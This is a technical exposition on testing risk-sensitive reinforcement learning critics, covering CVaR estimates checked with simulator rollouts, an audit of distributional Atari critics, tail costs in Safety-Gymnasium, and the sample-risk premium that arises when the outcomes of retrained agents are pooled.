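In a simulator, the designer can let the agent choose an action or policy, then run new episodes of it to estimate its risk. For normally distributed returns at $\alpha = 0.05$, about 2,400 episodes reduce the standard error of the CVaR estimate to 0.05 standard deviations and make the plug-in bias negligible. This requires no prior, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulator models rare events.

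With a fixed dataset, the best method depends on how many bad outcomes it contains. If each half would still contain dozens of tail outcomes, splitting by episode is simple and requires few assumptions. If there are fewer tail outcomes but the actions are similar, shrinkage makes better use of the data. Simultaneous bounds are safer when a wrong choice could be dangerous, and if they are too wide to permit any action, that is a reason to collect more data. If the dataset contains no examples of a particular disaster, every method needs an assumption from outside the data to account for it.

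During live learning, two critics can reduce the bias in training targets, and shrinkage can keep the agent from favoring actions it has hardly tried. Each trip after the choice provides fresh evidence about the chosen action, but the agent must keep that evidence when it switches to another action. If it abandons every shortcut after the first crash, the shortcuts still in use will always have no recorded crashes. An agent that checks a bound after every trip also has many chances to stop when the results happen to look good, so it needs bounds that hold simultaneously for all actions and at every time it checks.

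## Testing a trained agent's tail estimates against real outcomes

A designer with a simulator can measure an agent's risk underestimate directly by restarting from a state the agent has visited, repeating the agent's chosen action many times, and comparing the worst results with the critic's estimate. For the shortcut with ten lucky trips, the critic's CVaR estimate is 10. Of 2,400 simulated trips, about 240 would end in a crash and the worst fifth would average about −5, so the risk underestimate is about 15.

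Researchers have long compared estimated mean returns with real outcomes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) trained agents on six Atari games, then ran them again and averaged the discounted return that followed each visited state. The estimates of DQN, the standard neural version of Q-learning, ended up consistently above these returns. In the two most extreme games, the agent's score fell when the overestimation began. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) made a similar comparison on 57 games and found that Double DQN still overestimated in all but one.

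Checking an agent's tail estimates requires a set of rollouts, or simulated episodes, from each tested state. One return per state is enough to check mean estimates, but pooling those returns across states can give a misleading tail. Suppose half the states always return 0 and the other half always return 10. The average CVaR over these states is 5, but the worst fifth of the pooled returns averages 0, so a perfect critic would appear to underestimate risk by 5.

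### The procedure

1. Freeze the agent, so that neither its critic nor its policy changes during the test.
2. Run the agent and save a copy of the simulator at randomly chosen steps. Don't use the critic's estimates to pick the states, because testing only the most promising ones would add another selection bias.
3. At each saved state, record the estimated CVaR of the agent's chosen action $a^*$ and of an alternative $b$ drawn at random from the other actions.
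4. Restart the simulator from the saved state with a new random seed, force one of these two actions, and let the frozen policy continue until the episode ends. Repeat this many times for each action.
5. Compute the discounted return of every rollout and average the worst $\alpha$ fraction for each action.

The gap for an action is

$$G(s,a) = \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}(s,a) - \mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{rollout}}_{\alpha}(s,a) .$$

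For costs, the order of the two terms is reversed. The average of $G(s,a^*)$ over the tested states is the agent's average risk underestimate. The average of $G(s,a^*) - G(s,b)$ indicates how much of that underestimate comes from selection at the tested state, because an error that affects both actions equally cancels out.

The difference somewhat overstates the selection bias. With $m$ equally good actions and independent errors that average zero, the alternative's estimate is too low on average, because the agent has already taken the highest one. The difference is then $m/(m-1)$ times the selection bias. In the earlier example with ten identical actions, the difference would be 0.42, while the bias is 0.38. With two actions, the difference would be twice the bias.

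Bootstrapping causes a larger problem in the opposite direction. In the recursion for accumulated bias, with five actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, repeated selection made every estimate too high by 66. Both the chosen action and the alternative contain that error, so their gaps would differ by only about 0.8, even though selection caused the whole error. A large gap that is nearly the same for both actions therefore doesn't rule out selection during training. The designer can test for it by training a new critic on fresh episodes of the frozen policy, with targets that contain no maximum. If the gap disappears, it came from how the old critic was trained rather than from the network's capacity.

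The critic may also have had more data on one action than on the other. An online agent has usually tried its chosen action more often, which makes that estimate more accurate, while the critic may have to extrapolate for the alternative. Reporting both gaps as well as their difference makes such cases easier to recognize.

### Matching the rollouts to the estimate

The rollouts must follow the policy that the critic's estimates assume. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three ways of applying CVaR to a sequence of decisions, which can lead to different choices. In one of its examples, an agent that uses the same $\alpha$ at every step makes a plan at the first state and abandons it at the next. To keep to the plan, it would have to raise $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 along the way. If the critic's estimates assume that adjustment, the agent must also make it during the rollouts. If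 the agent tracks a threshold, as in Lim and Malik's method, the saved threshold must be restored along with the simulator's state.

Dynamic CVaR reapplies the risk measure at every step, so its correct value generally differs from the average of the worst total returns. In another example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, an agent using dynamic CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. Comparing its estimates with the worst tenth of total returns would make a correct critic look far too pessimistic.

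The observed returns must also use the same rewards and discounting as the agent's training. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so Nagarajan and colleagues clipped the observed rewards before comparing. When a time limit cut an episode short, they added the critic's estimate for the last state. This seldom mattered, because in 37 of the 57 games no evaluation episode reached the limit. In a test of tail risk it is safer to let the episode continue, since an optimistic final estimate could hide a later disaster. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005% of its size, so very long rollouts are rarely necessary.

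Sometimes the agent cannot observe everything that affects its return. For example, two saved copies of the simulator may look identical to the robot even though one has a forklift behind the next corner. The best possible critic would predict the mixture of returns from both cases, and the CVaR of that mixture is at most the average of the two separate CVaRs. Comparing this critic with rollouts from each copy separately can therefore make it look too pessimistic. Evaluators can avoid this error by starting rollouts from several copies that share an observation and pooling the returns in the proportions in which those copies occur.

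### How many rollouts

The earlier figure of about 2,400 episodes, about 120 of them in the tail, applies to each action separately. It gives a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations when returns are normal and $\alpha = 0.05$. Fewer rollouts per state are enough if the designer needs only the average gap across states. With 100 states and 240 rollouts each, the simulation error in the average is about 0.016 standard deviations. But each CVaR estimated from 240 rollouts has a plug-in bias of about 0.02, which does not average out across states and makes the critic look slightly less optimistic than it is. This bias cancels in the difference between two actions with similar returns.

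Heavier tails require more rollouts for the same precision. The Student-t returns in the earlier example have three times the standard error, so they need nine times as many rollouts, or roughly 22,000. An extreme-value model can reduce this number. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* also derives confidence intervals for its estimate, and at reasonable sample sizes these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

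Tail estimates are harder to test when disasters are rarer. In the earlier example with a disaster rate of 1%, 2,400 rollouts contain about 24 disasters, and the CVaR of −20 has a standard error of about 4. A loss of 10,000 with a probability of one in 10,000 produces the same CVaR, but 2,400 rollouts would contain no such loss 79% of the time. A critic whose estimate left out that loss would then pass the test.

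*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reduces this problem by testing the agent mostly in situations where it is likely to fail. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough data, so the method predicts these situations from the failures of related but less robust agents. It corrects for the uneven sampling to keep the estimated failure probability unbiased. In simulated driving and humanoid control, it found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. The same approach could help estimate CVaR, but CVaR also depends on the size of the losses, which a failure rate does not measure.

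### The July 2026 audit

Prasad's audit used restarts of this kind for a different purpose, which was to check whether the trade-offs a critic predicts are real. In such a trade-off, one of two actions is safer but less rewarding in good outcomes. The audit covered Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, three simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. Prasad trained five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents on each game, for a total of 33 training runs.

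For each agent, the audit collected 2,000 states and compared the two actions with the highest estimated means. It measured the predicted trade-off by the excess Wasserstein gap,

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\theta_i(s,a_1)-\theta_i(s,a_2)\big| \;-\; |\mu_1-\mu_2| ,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the atoms and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the means of the two predicted distributions. The first term is the average distance between matching atoms, and the second removes the part that a difference in means accounts for. The result is zero if one action is at least as good at every quantile. It is positive if each action is better somewhere, which is when a risk-averse agent might choose differently from one that compares means.

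The road and the shortcut with its known crash rate both have a mean of 7. The road is better by 26 at the lowest atom and worse by a total of 26 at the other nine, so $\Delta = 52/10 = 5.2$. The lucky shortcut has all its atoms at 10, and its $\Delta$ is 0 because the critic predicts that it is better than the road at every quantile. Missing a real trade-off in this way is one of the most dangerous errors for a risk-averse agent, but a ranking by $\Delta$ puts it at the bottom.

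Prasad divided each agent's states into seven bands by $\Delta$ and tested seven states from each band, with 2,000 rollouts for both actions at every state. Each rollout continued under the agent's greedy policy for up to 1,000 steps. The audit then applied two tests:

- It confirmed a trade-off if the excess in the rollouts was larger than chance would produce. To find out what chance produces, it split the rollouts of a single action into two halves and computed the excess between them (a permutation test).
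- It refuted a prediction if the predicted excess was larger than the rollouts could plausibly support. It redrew the rollouts many times with repetition (a bootstrap) and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting excesses as the limit.

If a prediction failed both tests, the audit neither confirmed nor refuted it. Because the audit ran hundreds of tests, Prasad also applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 10%.

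The table gives the percentage of predictions that the audit refuted among the top 2% of states ranked by $\Delta$, with the percentage for the remaining states in brackets.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) |
| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) |

In these 33 runs, the audit did not confirm any trade-offs after the correction. Predicted and observed excess were essentially uncorrelated. The clearest errors occurred in Breakout once the agent could no longer save the ball. All 2,000 rollouts gave the same return for both actions, but the critic predicted a trade-off of up to 0.44. A fifth of the top QR-DQN states in Breakout were of this type.

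The high refutation rates need careful interpretation because only large predictions can be refuted. Prasad therefore shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its tested states and repeated the test. The audit refuted 81% of the top predictions after shuffling, compared with 79% before, so the critics did no better than chance at predicting which states had the largest trade-offs.

### Whether the audit could have found real risk

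Finding no real trade-offs could mean that the test was too weak. To check, Prasad built a ten-step corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus an amount the agent can see. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs it tested, and the rest were at steps where the gamble's size was zero. The critic's predictions correlated with the truth at 0.92. With gambles as small as 0.05, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs.

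These controls show that the test can detect some risk. In MinAtar, it could typically detect trade-offs above about 0.07, and most of the top predictions were larger than that. But the corridor is much easier for a critic, because the gamble's reward arrives immediately and the observation includes the gamble's size. Prasad acknowledges that there are no similar known answers for small risks that develop through a game's own dynamics.

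For pretrained QR-DQN agents on full-size Atari, the audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only two of 14 in Seaquest, where the predictions were small. The agents had trained without the random action repeats that Prasad used in the test, so these results are weaker evidence than those from MinAtar.

### Two mistakes that produce convincing results

Prasad's first attempt at the audit made all the predicted risk look false because the restarts had copied the simulator's random number generator along with its state, so every rollout had the same future. The software reported no error, and Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with randomly appearing objects had become predictable.

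The same mistake would spoil a direct test of CVaR. If all 2,400 trips through the shortcut repeat one future, their CVaR is that trip's return, which is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Averaged over many tested states, the measured CVaR would be about 7, the mean return, instead of the true CVaR of −5. The lucky shortcut's estimate of 10 would then appear only 3 too high instead of 15, and a correct estimate of −5 would appear 12 too low.

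The second mistake is to ignore the noise floor. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the measured excess is positive even when there is no trade-off. In a Breakout state with widely varying returns, this excess averaged about 0.07 with 200 rollouts and exceeded about 0.22 in one case out of twenty. A pilot audit that counted any excess above 0.05 as real confirmed two thirds of the predicted trade-offs, but all of those were noise. The noise floor falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the final audit compared the excess in each state with an estimate of what chance alone would produce there.

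The signed gap $G$ has no such floor, apart from the small plug-in bias, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The average absolute gap, however, would be 0.04 even if every critic estimate were exact, assuming each rollout CVaR had a standard error of 0.05.

### Whether the CVaR advice helped

The audit also tested whether the critics' CVaR estimates led to safer choices. Prasad took the top 2% of states and kept those where the rollouts established which of the two actions had the better CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$. The table compares choosing by estimated CVaR with choosing by estimated mean. Regret is the average loss in true CVaR compared with the safer action.

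| Critic | Game | States | Safer choice by CVaR | Safer choice by mean | Regret by CVaR | Regret by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51 | Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51 | Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

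With QR-DQN, the CVaR advice helped in Breakout but chose the safer action less often than chance in Seaquest. With IQN, it also helped in Breakout, was no better than chance in Seaquest and did harm in Asterix. Prasad found no rule for predicting when to trust the advice. The exact percentages are uncertain because the numbers of states are small and states from the same trained agent may share errors.

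One action can be better than another at every quantile, so a real difference in CVaR does not require a trade-off. The advantage in Breakout may therefore come from errors in the estimated means that happened not to affect the lower atoms.

An agent can also choose well with inaccurate tail estimates. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares critics on a small task where the best policy has a CVaR of −18.50 at $\alpha = 0.1$. IQN and C51 both found that policy with all six random seeds, although IQN's tail error was 5.3 and C51's was 1.3. Two critics that generate returns by gradually transforming random noise had tail errors of about 8 and found the best policy with five of six seeds. A third critic of this kind, whose training paired noise and returns at random, had an error of about 48 and never found it. An error of 5 was harmless for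 ranking actions in this task, but it could matter for a robot that stops when its estimated CVaR falls below a limit.

### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried three remedies, each with three seeds per game. The first was to train QR-DQN to select actions by CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, both when acting and when computing its targets, and to test it under the same policy. The audit refuted 88–98% of the top predictions and confirmed none. The agents still scored well, so their scores did not reveal the failed predictions.

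Averaging the quantiles of an ensemble of five critics lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. It also produced eight confirmed trade-offs, all in Breakout, but the correlation between predicted and observed excess stayed close to zero. The five critics learned from the same stored experience, which limits how much their errors can differ.

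The last remedy, recalibration, fitted a rescaling of the predictions on one set of states and applied it to another. In the corridor, this removed all the refuted predictions and kept nearly all the real trade-offs. But rescaling cannot make predictions useful if they are unrelated to the truth. In MinAtar, it reduced refutations only by shrinking the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, which left none large enough to indicate a real trade-off.

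### How much of this is the optimizer's curse

The audit tests predicted differences between two actions, so it misses any error that shifts both distributions equally and does not measure the average risk underestimate. Both actions are among the agent's highest-ranked, so selection may have inflated both estimates. As the lucky shortcut illustrates, $\Delta$ can be low even when the agent greatly underestimates risk, and a trade-off can be refuted even when a CVaR estimate is too pessimistic.

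Prasad attributes part of the result to a kind of winner's curse, in selecting states rather than actions. Ranking 2,000 states by predicted trade-off puts the largest errors at the top, much as ranking actions by estimated CVaR favors the most overestimated action. This explains why the most striking predictions are the least reliable, but not why the critics make errors at all.

Prasad attributes this to the training process: bootstrapped targets, a changing policy, a fixed representation that only approximates the distributions, and optimization noise. Several findings support this explanation. The false trade-offs were already present after 500,000 of 3 million training steps, and their refutation rate stayed between 81% and 88% while the Breakout score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents trained with different seeds rarely agreed on them. The same network could also fit the true distributions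 when trained on them directly, so lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

The maximum in the training targets may also contribute, because all of these agents learned from targets that used their highest-ranked next action. The audit did not test this by removing the maximum and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Training the same critics to evaluate a fixed policy would do that. Prasad has released the trained agents and the raw returns, so other researchers could compute each chosen action's estimated CVaR minus its rollout CVaR without running new episodes.

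### Realized tail costs in Safety-Gymnasium

A safe agent can go far over budget in its worst episodes without any error in a tail estimate. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards, with a budget of 25 for the total cost per episode. Each finished policy then ran for 100 episodes, and the average cost of the ten worst is the cost CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives averages over one to four training runs.

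| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Cost CVaR | CVaR as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
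| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

These algorithms limit the mean cost and never estimate the tail, so most of this excess is not selection bias in estimated tail risk. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean cost of 10, well within the budget, and a CVaR of 100. An algorithm could choose this policy even with perfect cost estimates.

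Every algorithm except CPO also exceeded the budget on average. For TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the mean cost was 1.9 times the budget, and the CVaR was 2.3 times the mean. Underestimated mean costs could explain part of the factor of 1.9. Gao and colleagues designed MICE to correct this underestimation, and CAL also addresses it. The policy may also exceed the budget because the cost penalty adjusts too slowly or because the task is difficult. The study does not separate these causes.

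Comparing a critic's estimate with the budget would also be misleading, because the critics discount future costs while the budget applies to the undiscounted total. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of 2.5, so a perfect critic would seem to underestimate the cost tenfold.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried to control the tail directly by testing four types of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, including a quantile cost critic that penalizes actions with a high estimated CVaR. As the penalties grew stronger, returns fell towards zero, but the cost CVaR stayed above about 130, which was over budget in every setting tested. A quantile critic can suffer from the optimizer's curse, but they report only realized costs, not the critic's estimates, so how much it underestimated risk is unknown.

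Results on simulated walking and running were better. An algorithm with quantile cost critics and optimistic exploration kept the CVaR within the budget on every seed in three of four tasks. On the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming varied its components, a version that penalized only the mean cost also kept the CVaR within the budget on every seed. They suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, as it could in locomotion but not in navigation. But every success was in locomotion, so some other difference between locomotion and navigation might be responsible.

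An agent can stay within its cost budget in most episodes and still have very high costs in the rest, so the tail has to be measured directly. In one navigation run with two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, but the cost CVaR was 116. With 100 test episodes, each CVaR estimate depends on only the ten worst outcomes, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

### Pooling the outcomes of retrained agents

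A company may train the same kind of agent many times, each time on new data, and deploy every version. It can then measure the CVaR of each agent's outcomes and average the results, or pool all the outcomes and measure the CVaR once. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, prove that the pooled CVaR is always at least as bad as the average, and they call the difference the sample-risk premium.

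Their simplest example has two actions. One always costs 1, and the other costs 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both have a cost CVaR of 1. Each agent sees some past outcomes of the second action. It picks the first action if the earliest outcome was 2, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second otherwise. Every agent therefore chooses an optimal action, and the average CVaR is 1. But the pooled costs are 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half averages 1.25, so the premium is 0.25.

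The premium arises because the pooled tail has a single cutoff. Averaging takes the worst half of each agent's own outcomes, which for an agent with the uncertain action includes some costs of 0. Pooling replaces most of these with costs of 1 from other agents. For returns, let $\phi_A(\nu)$ be the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula maximizes over the threshold $\nu$, applied to agent $A$'s returns. Then

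$$\underbrace{\sup_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\phi_A(\nu)\big]}_{\text{pooled CVaR}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\sup_{\nu}\,\phi_A(\nu)\Big]}_{\text{average CVaR}} ,$$

because one threshold for all agents cannot do better than a separate threshold for each. The two sides are equal if the same threshold is best for every agent. With means there is no threshold, so pooling and averaging always agree. RACER's pooled critics obey the same inequality, but there the distributions are predictions, while here they are the agents' real outcomes.

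The optimizer's curse is a gap between an estimate and the truth. The sample-risk premium is a gap between two true measures of risk, and it can be positive even if every agent estimates its own CVaR exactly. The delivery robots can have both. Suppose many robots each make ten trips through each of five shortcuts. About 88% find a shortcut with no crashes and take it, and the rest take the road. The chosen routes then have the following average values at $\alpha = 0.2$:

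| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average estimated CVaR | 9.5 |
| Average true CVaR | −3.7 |
| CVaR of all trips pooled | −4.9 |

The risk underestimate is 13.2 and the sample-risk premium is 1.2. Someone who compared the average estimate with the pooled trips would find a difference of 14.4, the sum of the two, and attribute all of it to the critics.

When agents choose well, the premium can be larger than the loss from worse choices. For costs, Besbes and Rieger define regret as the pooled CVaR minus the best CVaR possible with a known distribution. The premium made up about 74–97% of this regret in their numerical examples. In one example, a retailer must decide how much to order before knowing demand. The premium was 76% of the regret with 110 past observations and 97% with 6,430. The regret fell from about 0.010 to 0.0014, on a scale where the largest possible demand is 1 and each item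 sells for 1. The premium's share grew because the premium shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in this example, while the loss from choosing worse orders shrinks as $1/n$.

The percentages in these examples apply only to single decisions, but the inequality also holds for agents that act over many steps, because it depends only on their return distributions. Tetteh and Fleming computed the cost CVaR for each training run and then averaged, so pooling all the episodes from runs of the same algorithm would have given an equal or higher tail cost. Someone using one robot needs that robot's own CVaR, while a company that pays for every crash in a fleet of separately trained robots needs the pooled CVaR.
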